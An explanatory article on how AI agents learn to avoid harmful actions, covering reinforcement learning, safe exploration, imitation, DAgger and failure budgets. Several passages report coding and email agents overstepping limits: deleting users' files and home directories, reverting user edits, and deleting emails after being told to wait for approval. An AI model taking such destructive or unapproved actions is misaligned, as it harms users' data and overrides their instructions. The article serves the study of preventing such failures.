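# How AI agents learn safety from their own mistakes

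## What learning safety from one's own mistakes means

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the controller of a robot or a language model that can run commands on a computer. Some of the actions available to it do harm, and developers can teach it to avoid them by giving it examples of safe behaviour to copy. They can also have it learn safety from its own mistakes, which means letting it fail, preferably where failure does little harm, and using the record of what went wrong to change what it does next time.

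Codex, OpenAI's family of coding models, is a small example of a failure that led to changed behaviour. A programmer may keep editing files while a coding agent is working on them. OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits. For instance, the command `git reset --hard` restores files to the last recorded version and erases any changes the programmer has made since.

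OpenAI then trained GPT-5.2-Codex on this situation. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. On a test of how well a model preserves a user's changes, four successive models scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76, with GPT-5.2-Codex the last of these. It scored only 0.01 higher than its predecessor, and the models differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the scores how much this training contributed.

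OpenAI kept the training for its next model and added prompting so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In July 2026 a different kind of deletion came to light when GPT-5.6 was found to have wiped some users' home directories, the folders that hold nearly everything a person keeps on a computer. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that the model typically tried to redefine the `HOME` variable as a temporary folder and deleted the real home directory by mistake. Most cases happened with full access and no sandbox (a walled-off area that limits what a program can touch). Training earlier models to leave users' edits alone had evidently not prevented this mistake. According to Techzine, OpenAI responded by changing its standing instructions to the model, steering users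 towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. In September OpenAI found its newer GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including those that cause data loss.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The Codex training was a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step, the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state s′. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with observations, actions and outcomes in order.

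The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can expect over the whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps long sums manageable, but an agent that discounts steeply gives almost no weight to harm that develops slowly. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 counts for about 35 in the current decision if it falls ten steps from now, and about 0.5 if it falls fifty steps from now.

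Many methods work by estimating Q(s,a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. In Q-learning, the classic version, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The expression in the outer parentheses is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in one update.

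*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Suppose the robot is next to the outlet and values mopping there at 8, because mopping is quick, and wiping with a dry cloth at 5. It mops, the mop goes into the outlet, the reward is −100 and the attempt ends, so there is no future term to add. With α = 0.1, the new estimate for mopping is 8 + 0.1 × (−100 − 8) = −2.8. The robot now rates the cloth higher, so one failure of its own has changed its preferred action.

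### Costs, limits and catastrophes

In that example the harm entered as negative reward. This is the simplest arrangement, but it puts clean floors and short circuits into one currency, and a designer who sets the penalty too low will get a robot for which enough cleaning makes up for the occasional fire. Researchers therefore often use a separate cost signal c, which might be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for any other. The task then becomes a constrained one:

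maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

while the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … stays at or below a limit d

The designer no longer has to decide how much cleaning a given harm is worth, only how much harm to tolerate. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the safety and accountability of autonomous systems, describes another approach besides penalties and constraints, called a shield. A shield is a filter that either removes dangerous actions from the agent's options before it chooses or replaces a dangerous choice with a safe one afterwards.

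The constrained version limits expected cost, which is an average over many attempts. Ignoring discounting, if each catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01, a policy that ends in catastrophe once in a hundred attempts satisfies the constraint. That may be acceptable for a spilled bucket, but it is a poor standard for an electrical fire.

It helps to distinguish suboptimal actions from catastrophes. A robot that mops the same patch twice only loses some time, so it can tolerate many such errors while it learns. A catastrophe is a failure bad enough that it should not happen twice, or at all. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) builds this distinction into its problem definition. Certain pairs of states and actions are labelled "catastrophic", and the agent does not know in advance which ones. Its aim is to maximise reward while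 never repeating a catastrophic mistake. The labels apply to pairs because few actions are disastrous in every state. For example, mopping is fine in the corridor, and deleting a folder is fine if it really is temporary.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) applied the label to states instead, and added danger states, from which a catastrophic state can follow. A learner can recognise a danger state before a catastrophe happens. A safety critic also provides early warning, using a learned function to estimate the chance that an action will lead to failure.

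### Where the lessons come from

An agent has to learn from some source which actions are catastrophic, and its own failures are one such source. They are relevant because they show the mistakes its particular policy makes in the situations that policy leads to. The drawback is that the agent has to make these mistakes before it can learn from them.

An agent can avoid having to make such mistakes by learning from demonstrations, which are trajectories produced by a human or another system. Amodei and colleagues suggested that expert trajectories might remove the need for exploration, or else provide a baseline policy from which the agent departs only slightly as it continues to learn. But a competent cleaner doesn't put a mop in an outlet, so the demonstration doesn't include that mistake. The agent can copy the cleaner's route without learning why the cleaner kept away from the wall, and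 it has little to guide it once it leaves that route.

With human intervention, a person watches the agent and blocks a harmful action before it takes effect, and the agent can still learn from its wrong choice. *Trial without Error* (2017) tested this scheme, using the number of blocked attempts to measure how many catastrophes the agent would have caused unsupervised. Intervention also requires less from people than demonstration does. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) addresses situations where safety is hard to write down as a rule, there are no demonstrations, even mediocre ones, and a person can judge only whether the current state is safe. Because a person may see the danger too late to avoid it, the method adds a learned model of the environment that the agent uses to look ahead. Amodei and colleagues also warned that an agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast,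 for people to judge.

Finally, an agent can learn from the failures of other agents. Shperberg and colleagues stored catastrophic state-action pairs in a database, which they considered especially useful where groups of agents perform various tasks over time in the same environment. After one robot has an accident, the others can avoid repeating it if their states and actions are similar enough for the record to apply.

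Real systems mix these sources. OpenAI used the failures of earlier Codex models to decide what GPT-5.2-Codex should practise, and the new model then learned from its own attempts.

### Failure has to come first

An agent that learns only from its own failures must fail before it can learn. *Trial without Error* points out that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents cannot learn a task with zero catastrophes, because they avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it. Shperberg and colleagues accepted this for agents with no prior knowledge of the dangers. Their model was a toddler who touches a hot stove once and never again. Avoiding repeated mistakes in this way is a weaker guarantee than avoiding them altogether.

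Ordinary learning methods don't provide even the weaker guarantee, partly because of exploration. A common method is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise. If the cleaning robot acts at random on 5% of its steps and has four actions to choose from, it will mop beside the outlet again on about one in eighty visits, however low it rates that action.

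An agent can also forget what it learned from a mistake. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* reports that a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q values with a neural network, kept revisiting catastrophic states in toy problems for as long as it went on learning. Once an agent becomes good at avoiding a catastrophe, it stops producing examples of it. Recent, uneventful experience then fills the training data, and nothing prevents the network from drifting back towards the old mistake.

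*Trial without Error* tested whether an agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because of randomness in its choices or because it forgot what it had learned. In the video game Pong, while a human overseer blocked catastrophic actions, the agent learned to avoid most of them, but the rate at which it attempted them settled at a low level above zero. The experimenters tried both removing the randomness from its choices and setting its learning rate to zero. The rate of attempts fell only when learning stopped, which points to forgetting. This means that an overseer who blocks bad actions during training cannot safely stop once the agent looks competent.

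Learning safety from one's own mistakes is part of a wider problem called "safe exploration". In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, and described it as arguably the most studied of them. An agent explores when it takes actions that don't look ideal given what it knows but that teach it about its environment. Common methods either picked actions at random or treated untried ones as if they would turn out well, so they made no attempt to avoid danger. Engineers added rules by hand to avoid it. For example, a learning helicopter might have a fixed routine that overrides its policy and gains height whenever it comes too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, conditions that are hard to meet for a machine that runs a power grid.

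Besides demonstrations and human checks, Amodei and colleagues proposed that agents learn about danger in simulation and then behave more conservatively in the real world. They also suggested letting an agent explore freely only where even its worst action is recoverable, as when a small drone is flying high enough for someone to rescue it. Designers could also optimise for worst-case instead of average performance, or allow only actions from which a trusted backup policy could recover. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) found the same concern in the research agendas of DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley, and grouped it under "safe learning", which means avoiding fatal mistakes during the learning phase.

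### When the agent is a language model

For a language-model agent, the state is mostly text: the user's request, the contents of files, the results of earlier commands. The action is text as well, either a reply or a tool call, which is a line that other software carries out. Willison (2025) recorded the line with which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

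The command deletes everything listed after it. Three of the items are folders a programmer might well want to clear out, but the `~/` at the end is shorthand for the user's entire home directory, which would be catastrophic to delete.

A language model starts with an advantage over the cleaning robot because its training text contains many warnings about this command, so it can learn of the danger without first wrecking a computer. But that knowledge has not been enough to prevent accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the model was a cause in 168 of them. In 76 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 27, it used a tool incorrectly; one agent tried to delete a file named "~" and removed the home directory instead. In 38, the model ignored explicit instructions.

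The lesson from such a failure can be stored in a note that the agent reads before later tasks, or trained into the model itself. In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who had told it to wait for approval. The software had compressed a long conversation into a summary that left out her instruction, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The agent then wrote a rule in its memory file to show the plan and get approval before acting. Notes in that file survive compression, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Neither outlet reported whether the rule changed the agent's later behavior.

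A saved note can change an agent's behaviour, for better or worse. In one test from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent had saved a user's wish to skip confirmations while deleting a scheduled job. During an unrelated task, it then cancelled an appointment without checking whose it was. It acted unsafely in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without it.

Training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, as it did for Codex. A lesson stored in the weights can't be lost through summarization, but later training can weaken it, even when the training data is harmless. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this loss in four models that had already been through safety training but scored poorly on safety when they worked as agents. Further safety training improved their scores dramatically,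 and 84% of the gain remained after the models were then trained for helpfulness.

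## Choosing between an agent's own failures and demonstrations

Demonstrations by a careful cleaner show a robot how to clean a floor, but they leave out dangerous mistakes such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A log of the robot's own accidents would include many such mistakes but would be of little use for learning to get a floor clean.

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for mobile robots. A successful run gives the robot actions to imitate, while a collision only shows it a region to avoid. If the robot hit a cabinet by driving forward, we know that driving forward was wrong, but not whether it should have turned left, turned right or stopped.

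### How small copying errors add up

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. In imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It trains on states the demonstrator visited, but then has to act in states its own actions lead to. If the robot turns slightly too wide, it reaches a spot where the cleaner never stood. Its next prediction is less reliable there, and a bad one takes it further off course. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

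Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the result as follows. A task lasts T steps, and each step costs something between 0 and 1. In states the expert visits, the copy departs from the expert's choice with probability e, averaged over the steps. Then:

total cost of the copy ≤ total cost of the expert + eT²

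The copy makes about eT errors per attempt. In the worst case, each error leaves it lost until the end, with a penalty of up to 1 for each of up to T steps, so the total extra penalty can reach about eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that means 0.1 errors per attempt at up to 100 each, or an extra penalty of 10. The penalty reaches 10 only if the robot makes its errors at the very start, for example by leaving through the wrong door in one attempt out of ten and mopping the wrong area until the end. If errors are equally likely at every step, the extra penalty is about 5. In some problems the penalty does grow as eT², so copying can't have a better general guarantee without further assumptions, though a particular robot may do much better.

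The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task and the learner copies it. Then the learner runs on its own, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. These corrections join the original demonstrations, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After some rounds the data includes the learner's typical mistakes together with the way back from them. Leaving out a small constant, the bound is now:

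total cost of the learner ≤ total cost of the expert + ueT

Here e is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With u = 1 the extra cost is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. DAgger also outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

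The comparison of 10 with 0.1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage because it uses the same e in both formulas. A low error rate is harder to achieve on the learner's own states, which are messier than the expert's. DAgger's guarantee also requires more training rounds as the task gets longer.

More importantly for safety, u is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistake. If getting back on course takes five steps, u is at most about 5 and the extra cost is at most 0.5. If the mop is already in the outlet, no expert can undo it, so u can be as large as T. The bound then returns to eT², and correction has no guaranteed advantage over copying. So the mathematical case for learning from one's own mistakes is strongest when they are recoverable. If they aren't, the agent has to practise where the damage isn't real, or someone has to stop it before it makes the mistake.

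According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), DAgger is still a standard method for reducing compounding errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when a robot's actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, faster than the quadratic bound suggests, even if the system being controlled is stable. Expert data with good coverage avoids this, which is a reason to have demonstrators start some runs from awkward positions.

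Language-model agents have the same difficulty. An early wrong command can change the files the agent reads later, so its later decisions start from a worse state. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) adapted DAgger to this setting by having a student model begin a programming task and a stronger teacher model take over partway through. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, this improved on ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) points out that a student's accumulated errors can also produce histories unfamiliar to the teacher, which makes the teacher's advice unreliable. Its method has the teacher intervene selectively instead of correcting every turn.

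### Inferring the rule behind safe demonstrations

Demonstrations may contain more information about danger than an agent learns by copying them. If a cleaner always walks around a rug when walking across it would be shorter, there is probably a reason. Inverse constraint learning algorithms search for such reasons by using safe demonstrations and the task's reward to infer the rule that kept the demonstrator from getting a higher reward.

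Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whatever its errand. Their method begins with a guessed constraint and trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can within it. It then compares this policy with the expert and adjusts the constraint c to make this difference as large as possible:

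(cost of the learned policy under c) − (cost of the expert under c)

Behaviour that pays well but that the expert avoids becomes costly, the policy trains again under the new constraint, and the process repeats.

The problem is ill-posed because if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, the demonstrations fit both equally well. In practice, the method tends to learn the stricter one. A learning policy usually tries a little of everything, so the easiest way to separate it from the expert is to forbid every state the expert did not enter, whether or not it is unsafe. A robot under that constraint can repeat the cleaner's route but can't clean a new room.

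Kim and colleagues respond with demonstrations of several tasks that share the same dangers. If the cleaner crosses the rug on the way to the kitchen, the rug can't be forbidden. They tested this in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot that could pass through walls but received a penalty of 1 for every step inside one. The ten tasks had starting points on the left of the maze and goals on the right.

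A constraint learned from a single task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work either. A single constraint fitted to the data from all ten tasks came close to the real walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts in both reward and violations.

According to the theory in the same paper, an exact answer requires a lot of data. In general, it takes as many suitably different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, so a toy room with 100 positions and four possible moves would need 400. The experts must also have had something to gain by breaking the rule, because otherwise their behavior doesn't show what is forbidden. With fewer tasks, the guarantee is weaker and covers only average safety over new tasks of the same kind. Like any limit on an average,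 it still allows a rare catastrophe.

*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that does not need an explicit rule. A classifier estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s belongs among the demonstrated ones. As φ(s) falls, the ordinary task reward counts less and a penalty of log φ(s) counts more. The penalty is 0 when φ(s) = 1 and about −4.6 when φ(s) = 0.01. SafeQIL also lowers the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states if it exceeds that of a demonstrated action used for comparison, so the agent is less likely to pursue a large reward far from the demonstrations.

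Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and trained every method with three random seeds. They compared SafeQIL with ordinary reinforcement learning and with VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each entry below gives the average reward, then the average safety cost.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrators |
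|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle without crossing a boundary | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Drive a car to press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by between 30% and 92% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. VICRL, a method that infers constraints, had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently lowers costs relative to such methods. On the two car tasks, VICRL's reward collapsed, while SafeQIL's was higher but still negative.

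The human column shows that the demonstrators had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks, so 40 safe examples were not enough to teach SafeQIL to act as safely as they did. SafeQIL practises in the simulator and runs into things, but it never receives a signal that a collision was harmful. It has to infer this from how unfamiliar the state looks, whereas an agent with a cost signal would learn it from the collision itself.

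### Safe behaviour is harder to copy to new tasks

A robot may copy a safe teacher well on familiar tasks and still behave unsafely on new ones. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that weak training methods are only part of the reason. They propose that the relation between a task and a safe way of doing it is more complicated than the relation between a task and a way of doing it without regard for safety. For example, if a drone's destination moves by a metre, a pilot who ignores obstacles changes course slightly, while one who avoids them may have to fly around the other side of a building.

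Their theory makes this precise for a simple class of control problems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and a disturbance. A task is a set of weights on deviations from the desired state. For each task there is a best controller that ignores safety, and another that does best under the worst disturbances within a fixed budget. Slutzky and colleagues compare how sharply each controller changes as the task changes. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the controller to change in the task. Earlier research links a larger constant to greater difficulty in generalising from examples. Under some technical conditions they prove:

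Lipschitz constant with safety ≥ k × Lipschitz constant without safety

k = α³ / ( a × (2 + 4b²/ρ) )

In this formula, a measures how strongly the current state carries over into the next, b measures how strongly actions affect the state, and ρ is the smallest penalty on using the controls. The factor α, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the extremes of these quantities coincide. If α, b and ρ are all 1, then a = 0.01 makes k about 17, so the safe controller is at least that many times as sensitive to the task. With a = 0.2, k is about 0.8, and the theorem doesn't show which is more sensitive. But in numerical estimates the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, including where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

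The experiments compared students of safe and unsafe teachers. In one, neural networks learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to 30 destinations and were then tested on 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, another coped with gusts whose force reached up to a fifth of the craft's weight, and the unsafe teacher ignored both dangers. All the students had tiny errors on familiar destinations. On new ones, the error was 25 for the student of the unsafe teacher, 145 for the student that had learned to avoid the cubes and 194 for the one that had learned to handle gusts. These errors measure squared distance from the teacher's action on a relative scale, not crashes.

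The language-model experiment used customer-management software, in which an agent creates and updates records of clients and sales. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules. For example, the rules required it to notify the user before saving personal data and to warn about a phone number that did not have ten digits. The student, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, never saw the rules and had to learn them from the actions of the teacher that had them. It trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on six new ones. Slutzky and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight random seeds.

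| Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The error is the share of the student's actions that do not exactly match the teacher's. It rose by about nine percentage points with the safe teacher and by about one with the unsafe teacher. This is good evidence that the safe teacher is harder to copy, but a mismatch is not always a safety failure. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions across the dataset and the unsafe teacher took 2,349, which suggests that around 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra steps the rules required, such as warnings. A student that left out a warning would get the same score as one that reworded it, although only leaving it out would be unsafe.

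The study also covers only imitation, as Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge. It gives developers a reason not to rely on safe demonstrations alone, but it doesn't show that lessons from an agent's own failures would carry over better. If safe behaviour is a more complicated function of the task, an agent that learns by trial and error has to learn the same function.

### Learning from successes and failures together

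Putting demonstrations and failures into one dataset can do harm, even though they have different gaps and so are natural to combine. Wang and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot that used a laser scanner to find its way without a map. Copying successful runs led to collisions in 13.1% of simulated trials. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log without further practice, led to collisions in 12.3% of trials when the log held only successes, and 14.8% when collision records were added with no distinction between the two kinds. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but there is no sign that the extra data helped.

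Their solution is to give the two kinds of data different jobs. Both train the part of the system that estimates values, so that actions leading towards a collision receive low estimates. Only successful runs train the policy, which copies each recorded action with this weight:

weight = exp( β × (Q(s,a) − V(s)) )

Q(s,a) is the estimated value of the action, and V(s) is a reference value for the state. With β = 1, an action that is 1 better than this reference gets a weight of 2.7, and one that is 2 worse gets 0.14. The robot never imitates a collision. If a successful run passed very close to a cabinet, recorded collisions at similar spots lower the estimated value of that manoeuvre, and the policy copies it less. A separate setting fixes the share of collisions in each training batch to keep them from dominating. Wang and colleagues report that this consistently reduced collisions while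 preserving the success rate, in simulation and on real robots.

Failures can also be useful without any demonstrations. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, studied tasks where reward is so rare that it gives an agent little guidance. They collected behaviour from a random policy, had people judge which examples were failures, and trained a classifier D to score how different the agent's current behaviour is from those failures. The agent receives λ × log D on top of any task reward, where λ is a fixed weight. This term is close to 0 when the behaviour is unlike the failures (D near 1) and falls to −2.3λ when the behaviour resembles them enough that D = 0.1.

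On most of six simulated movement tasks, the method earned higher returns than two methods that use expert demonstrations. With a simulated humanoid, for example, its average return was about 5,600, compared with 3,000 for the better of the two. Wu and Cao measured return, not harm, and found the method less effective in simple tasks. They also warn that people disagree about what counts as failure. The failures came from a random policy, so they may have little in common with a competent agent's subtler mistakes.

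*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines expert demonstrations with a language-model agent's own mistakes. At each state in a demonstration, the agent proposes a few alternative actions, carries them out and sees what happens. An agent learning to book flights, for example, might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The agent learns from the states that follow its actions, so it needs no reward.

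Zhang and colleagues turn these outcomes into training data in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In self-reflection, the model compares the outcomes of its own action and the expert's, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. For instance, a red shirt may suit the customer's taste but cost $30 when the budget is $20. The model then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

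Both methods beat plain imitation for all three models on all eight benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 47.3% to 58.6% with world modelling and to 58.2% with self-reflection. An eighth of the demonstrations was enough to surpass imitation on the full set there, and half was enough on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

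This seems to work because the model's explanations are based on consequences it observed. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, it made up plausible reasons, and its success rate on WebShop fell to 25.0%, lower than with no explanations at all. Training with the expert's actions as preferred answers and the agent's as rejected ones, without the outcomes, reached 53.1% before it collapsed.

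Zhang and colleagues tested task success, so we can only infer how their methods would affect safety. A model that has learned to predict the result of a deletion command might well issue it less often. But to learn this, the model must first be allowed to run the command, and someone must then restore the files. The method also explores only one step away from the expert's path, whereas DAgger trains on the states the learner reaches after a series of its own errors.

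*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) examines which parts of the training data should come from the agent. The teacher and student began as the same model, but the teacher was also given written advice about strategies and common failures. Either one could produce the history leading up to an action, and either could write the beginning of the action. The student then learned to continue the action as the teacher would, but without seeing the advice.

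Training on a history from the student followed by an action from the teacher worked best in 10 of 12 settings. More than 80% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with less than 20% of the teacher's, so the teacher had far more to correct in them. Students trained this way were also the best at recovering when Gao and colleagues restarted them partway through a failed attempt.

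Letting the student write both parts gave the worst results in every setting. A half-written bad command leaves the teacher few sensible ways to finish it. The share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% to 56% for the smaller of two Qwen models when half of the student's command was already in place. Adding a modest amount of this data to a mixture still helped, especially late in training.

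An agent may also need to know why its action was wrong. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), an expert model reviews each turn of the agent's own attempts and writes critiques of the faulty ones, while the correct turns remain as examples to imitate. Keeping the correct turns helped, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that an agent needs successes to learn what to do.

### Which source suits which situation

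The table applies these results to the choice a developer faces. Where a study measured only task success, the table's conclusions about safety are inferences.

| Situation | Source to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are recoverable and an expert is available | The agent's own attempts, with expert corrections | Extra cost grows as ueT instead of eT², with u small, as Ross and colleagues proved |
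| One mistake would be irreversible | Demonstrations, plus failures from simulation or old records | The expert can't recover either, so corrections come too late |
| Nobody can state the safety rule, but safe demonstrations exist for many tasks | Demonstrations, with an inferred constraint | Varied tasks rule out imaginary dangers, as in the maze of Kim and colleagues |
| Safe demonstrations exist for one task only | Demonstrations plus labelled failures | A constraint inferred from one task can forbid harmless behaviour |
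| A fixed log holds both successes and accidents | Both, with accidents used only to estimate values | Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from simply mixing them |
| There is no expert, reward is rare and failures are easy to recognise | Failures plus the task reward | Wu and Cao matched or beat demonstration-based methods on most tasks |
| A language-model agent has few demonstrations but can undo its actions | Demonstrations plus the outcomes of its own alternatives | Zhang and colleagues needed as little as an eighth of the demonstrations |
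| A language-model agent has a better-informed teacher | The agent's own histories with the teacher's actions | This was the best single source in 10 of 12 settings for Gao and colleagues |
| The agent will face kinds of task it has not practised | A mixture, with separate safety tests on new tasks | Copying a safe teacher carried over poorly for Slutzky and colleagues, who did not test learning from failures |

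## Deciding where the agent may fail and how often

Developers who want an agent to learn from its own failures have to decide how many failures they can accept and where these should happen. They can think of this as a failure budget, which covers all the harm the agent does while it is still learning a policy. This differs from the limit d in constrained reinforcement learning, which caps the expected harm from a given policy.

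### How many failures a lesson takes

If a hazard occurs with probability p in each episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish), the agent first encounters it after 1/p episodes on average. For p = 0.001, that is 1,000 episodes, but there is a 37% chance that the agent will complete 1,000 episodes without encountering it.

Measuring p takes much longer. If the agent fails k times in N independent episodes, the natural estimate of p is k/N, and its typical relative error is about 1/√k. An error of 10% therefore requires 100 failures, and the number of episodes is:

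N ≈ 100/p = 100/0.001 = 100,000

A "typical" error here is one standard deviation, so the estimate will fall within 10% of the truth about two times in three. Raising this to nineteen times in twenty takes nearly 400 failures and 400,000 episodes.

At a minute each, 100,000 episodes take 69 days, or 17 hours if 100 copies of the agent run in parallel. Running more copies takes less time but doesn't reduce the number of failures. A rarer hazard also requires the same 100 failures, spread over more episodes. That many failures would be a nuisance if the agent were spilling buckets, but unacceptable if it were causing electrical fires.

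A single failure shows that a hazard exists and may be enough to block a repeat, as in the database of Shperberg and colleagues. Developers need the other 99 only if they want to measure how often the hazard occurs. Progress slows as the agent improves, because failures become rarer. Once training has cut p to 0.0001, the next 100 failures take about a million episodes, and a test with no failures gives only an upper bound on p.

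### Where failure is cheap

In a simulator a fire burns nothing, and developers can start each episode wherever they like. If they always place the cleaning robot next to the outlet and it fails there one time in ten, 100 failures take only 1,000 episodes. To get p, they then have to multiply by the chance that the robot reaches the outlet in its ordinary work:

p = P(reaches the outlet) × P(fails there) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

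The simulator can get both numbers wrong. The first depends on how real homes are laid out, and the second on whether the simulated mop drips like a real one.

A sandbox suits agents that work on computers because developers can restore the files after every episode. GPT-5.6's deletions of home directories would have done little harm in one. However, because of the reset, an agent that deletes everything loses at most the reward left in that episode, so developers have to add a penalty that reflects what a user would have lost. They also can't take back anything that has left the sandbox, such as an email.

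Developers can instead start the agent on an easier version of the task, though *Learning to be Safe* (2020) notes that the agent must still visit unsafe states and actions there to learn about them. What the agent learns may then apply only to the easier version. For example, a robot that has practised only among slow-moving people may not leave enough room for people who move faster.

An agent can learn from logs of earlier agents without causing new failures, but nobody can add to those logs. If the failure probability per episode is p = 0.001, a log of 10,000 episodes holds about ten failures. That is enough to estimate p to within about 32%, but only for the earlier agent. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods that learn policies from logs. Every baseline exceeded the safety limit on at least one task. On a task with a simulated ant,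 three methods had more than twice the permitted safety cost, while another had none but earned no reward. PLS, the method the paper proposes, met the limit on every task, though it occasionally exceeded the limit while using results from deployment to adjust its policy.

### The first irreversible mistake

Failure does little harm in a simulator or sandbox because someone can restore the original state. Elsewhere, an agent can make some mistakes that it can never undo or make up for. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, reserve the word "catastrophe" for such mistakes. They point out that nearly all learning theory assumes every mistake is recoverable, for example because the agent is regularly reset or because no action has permanent effects.

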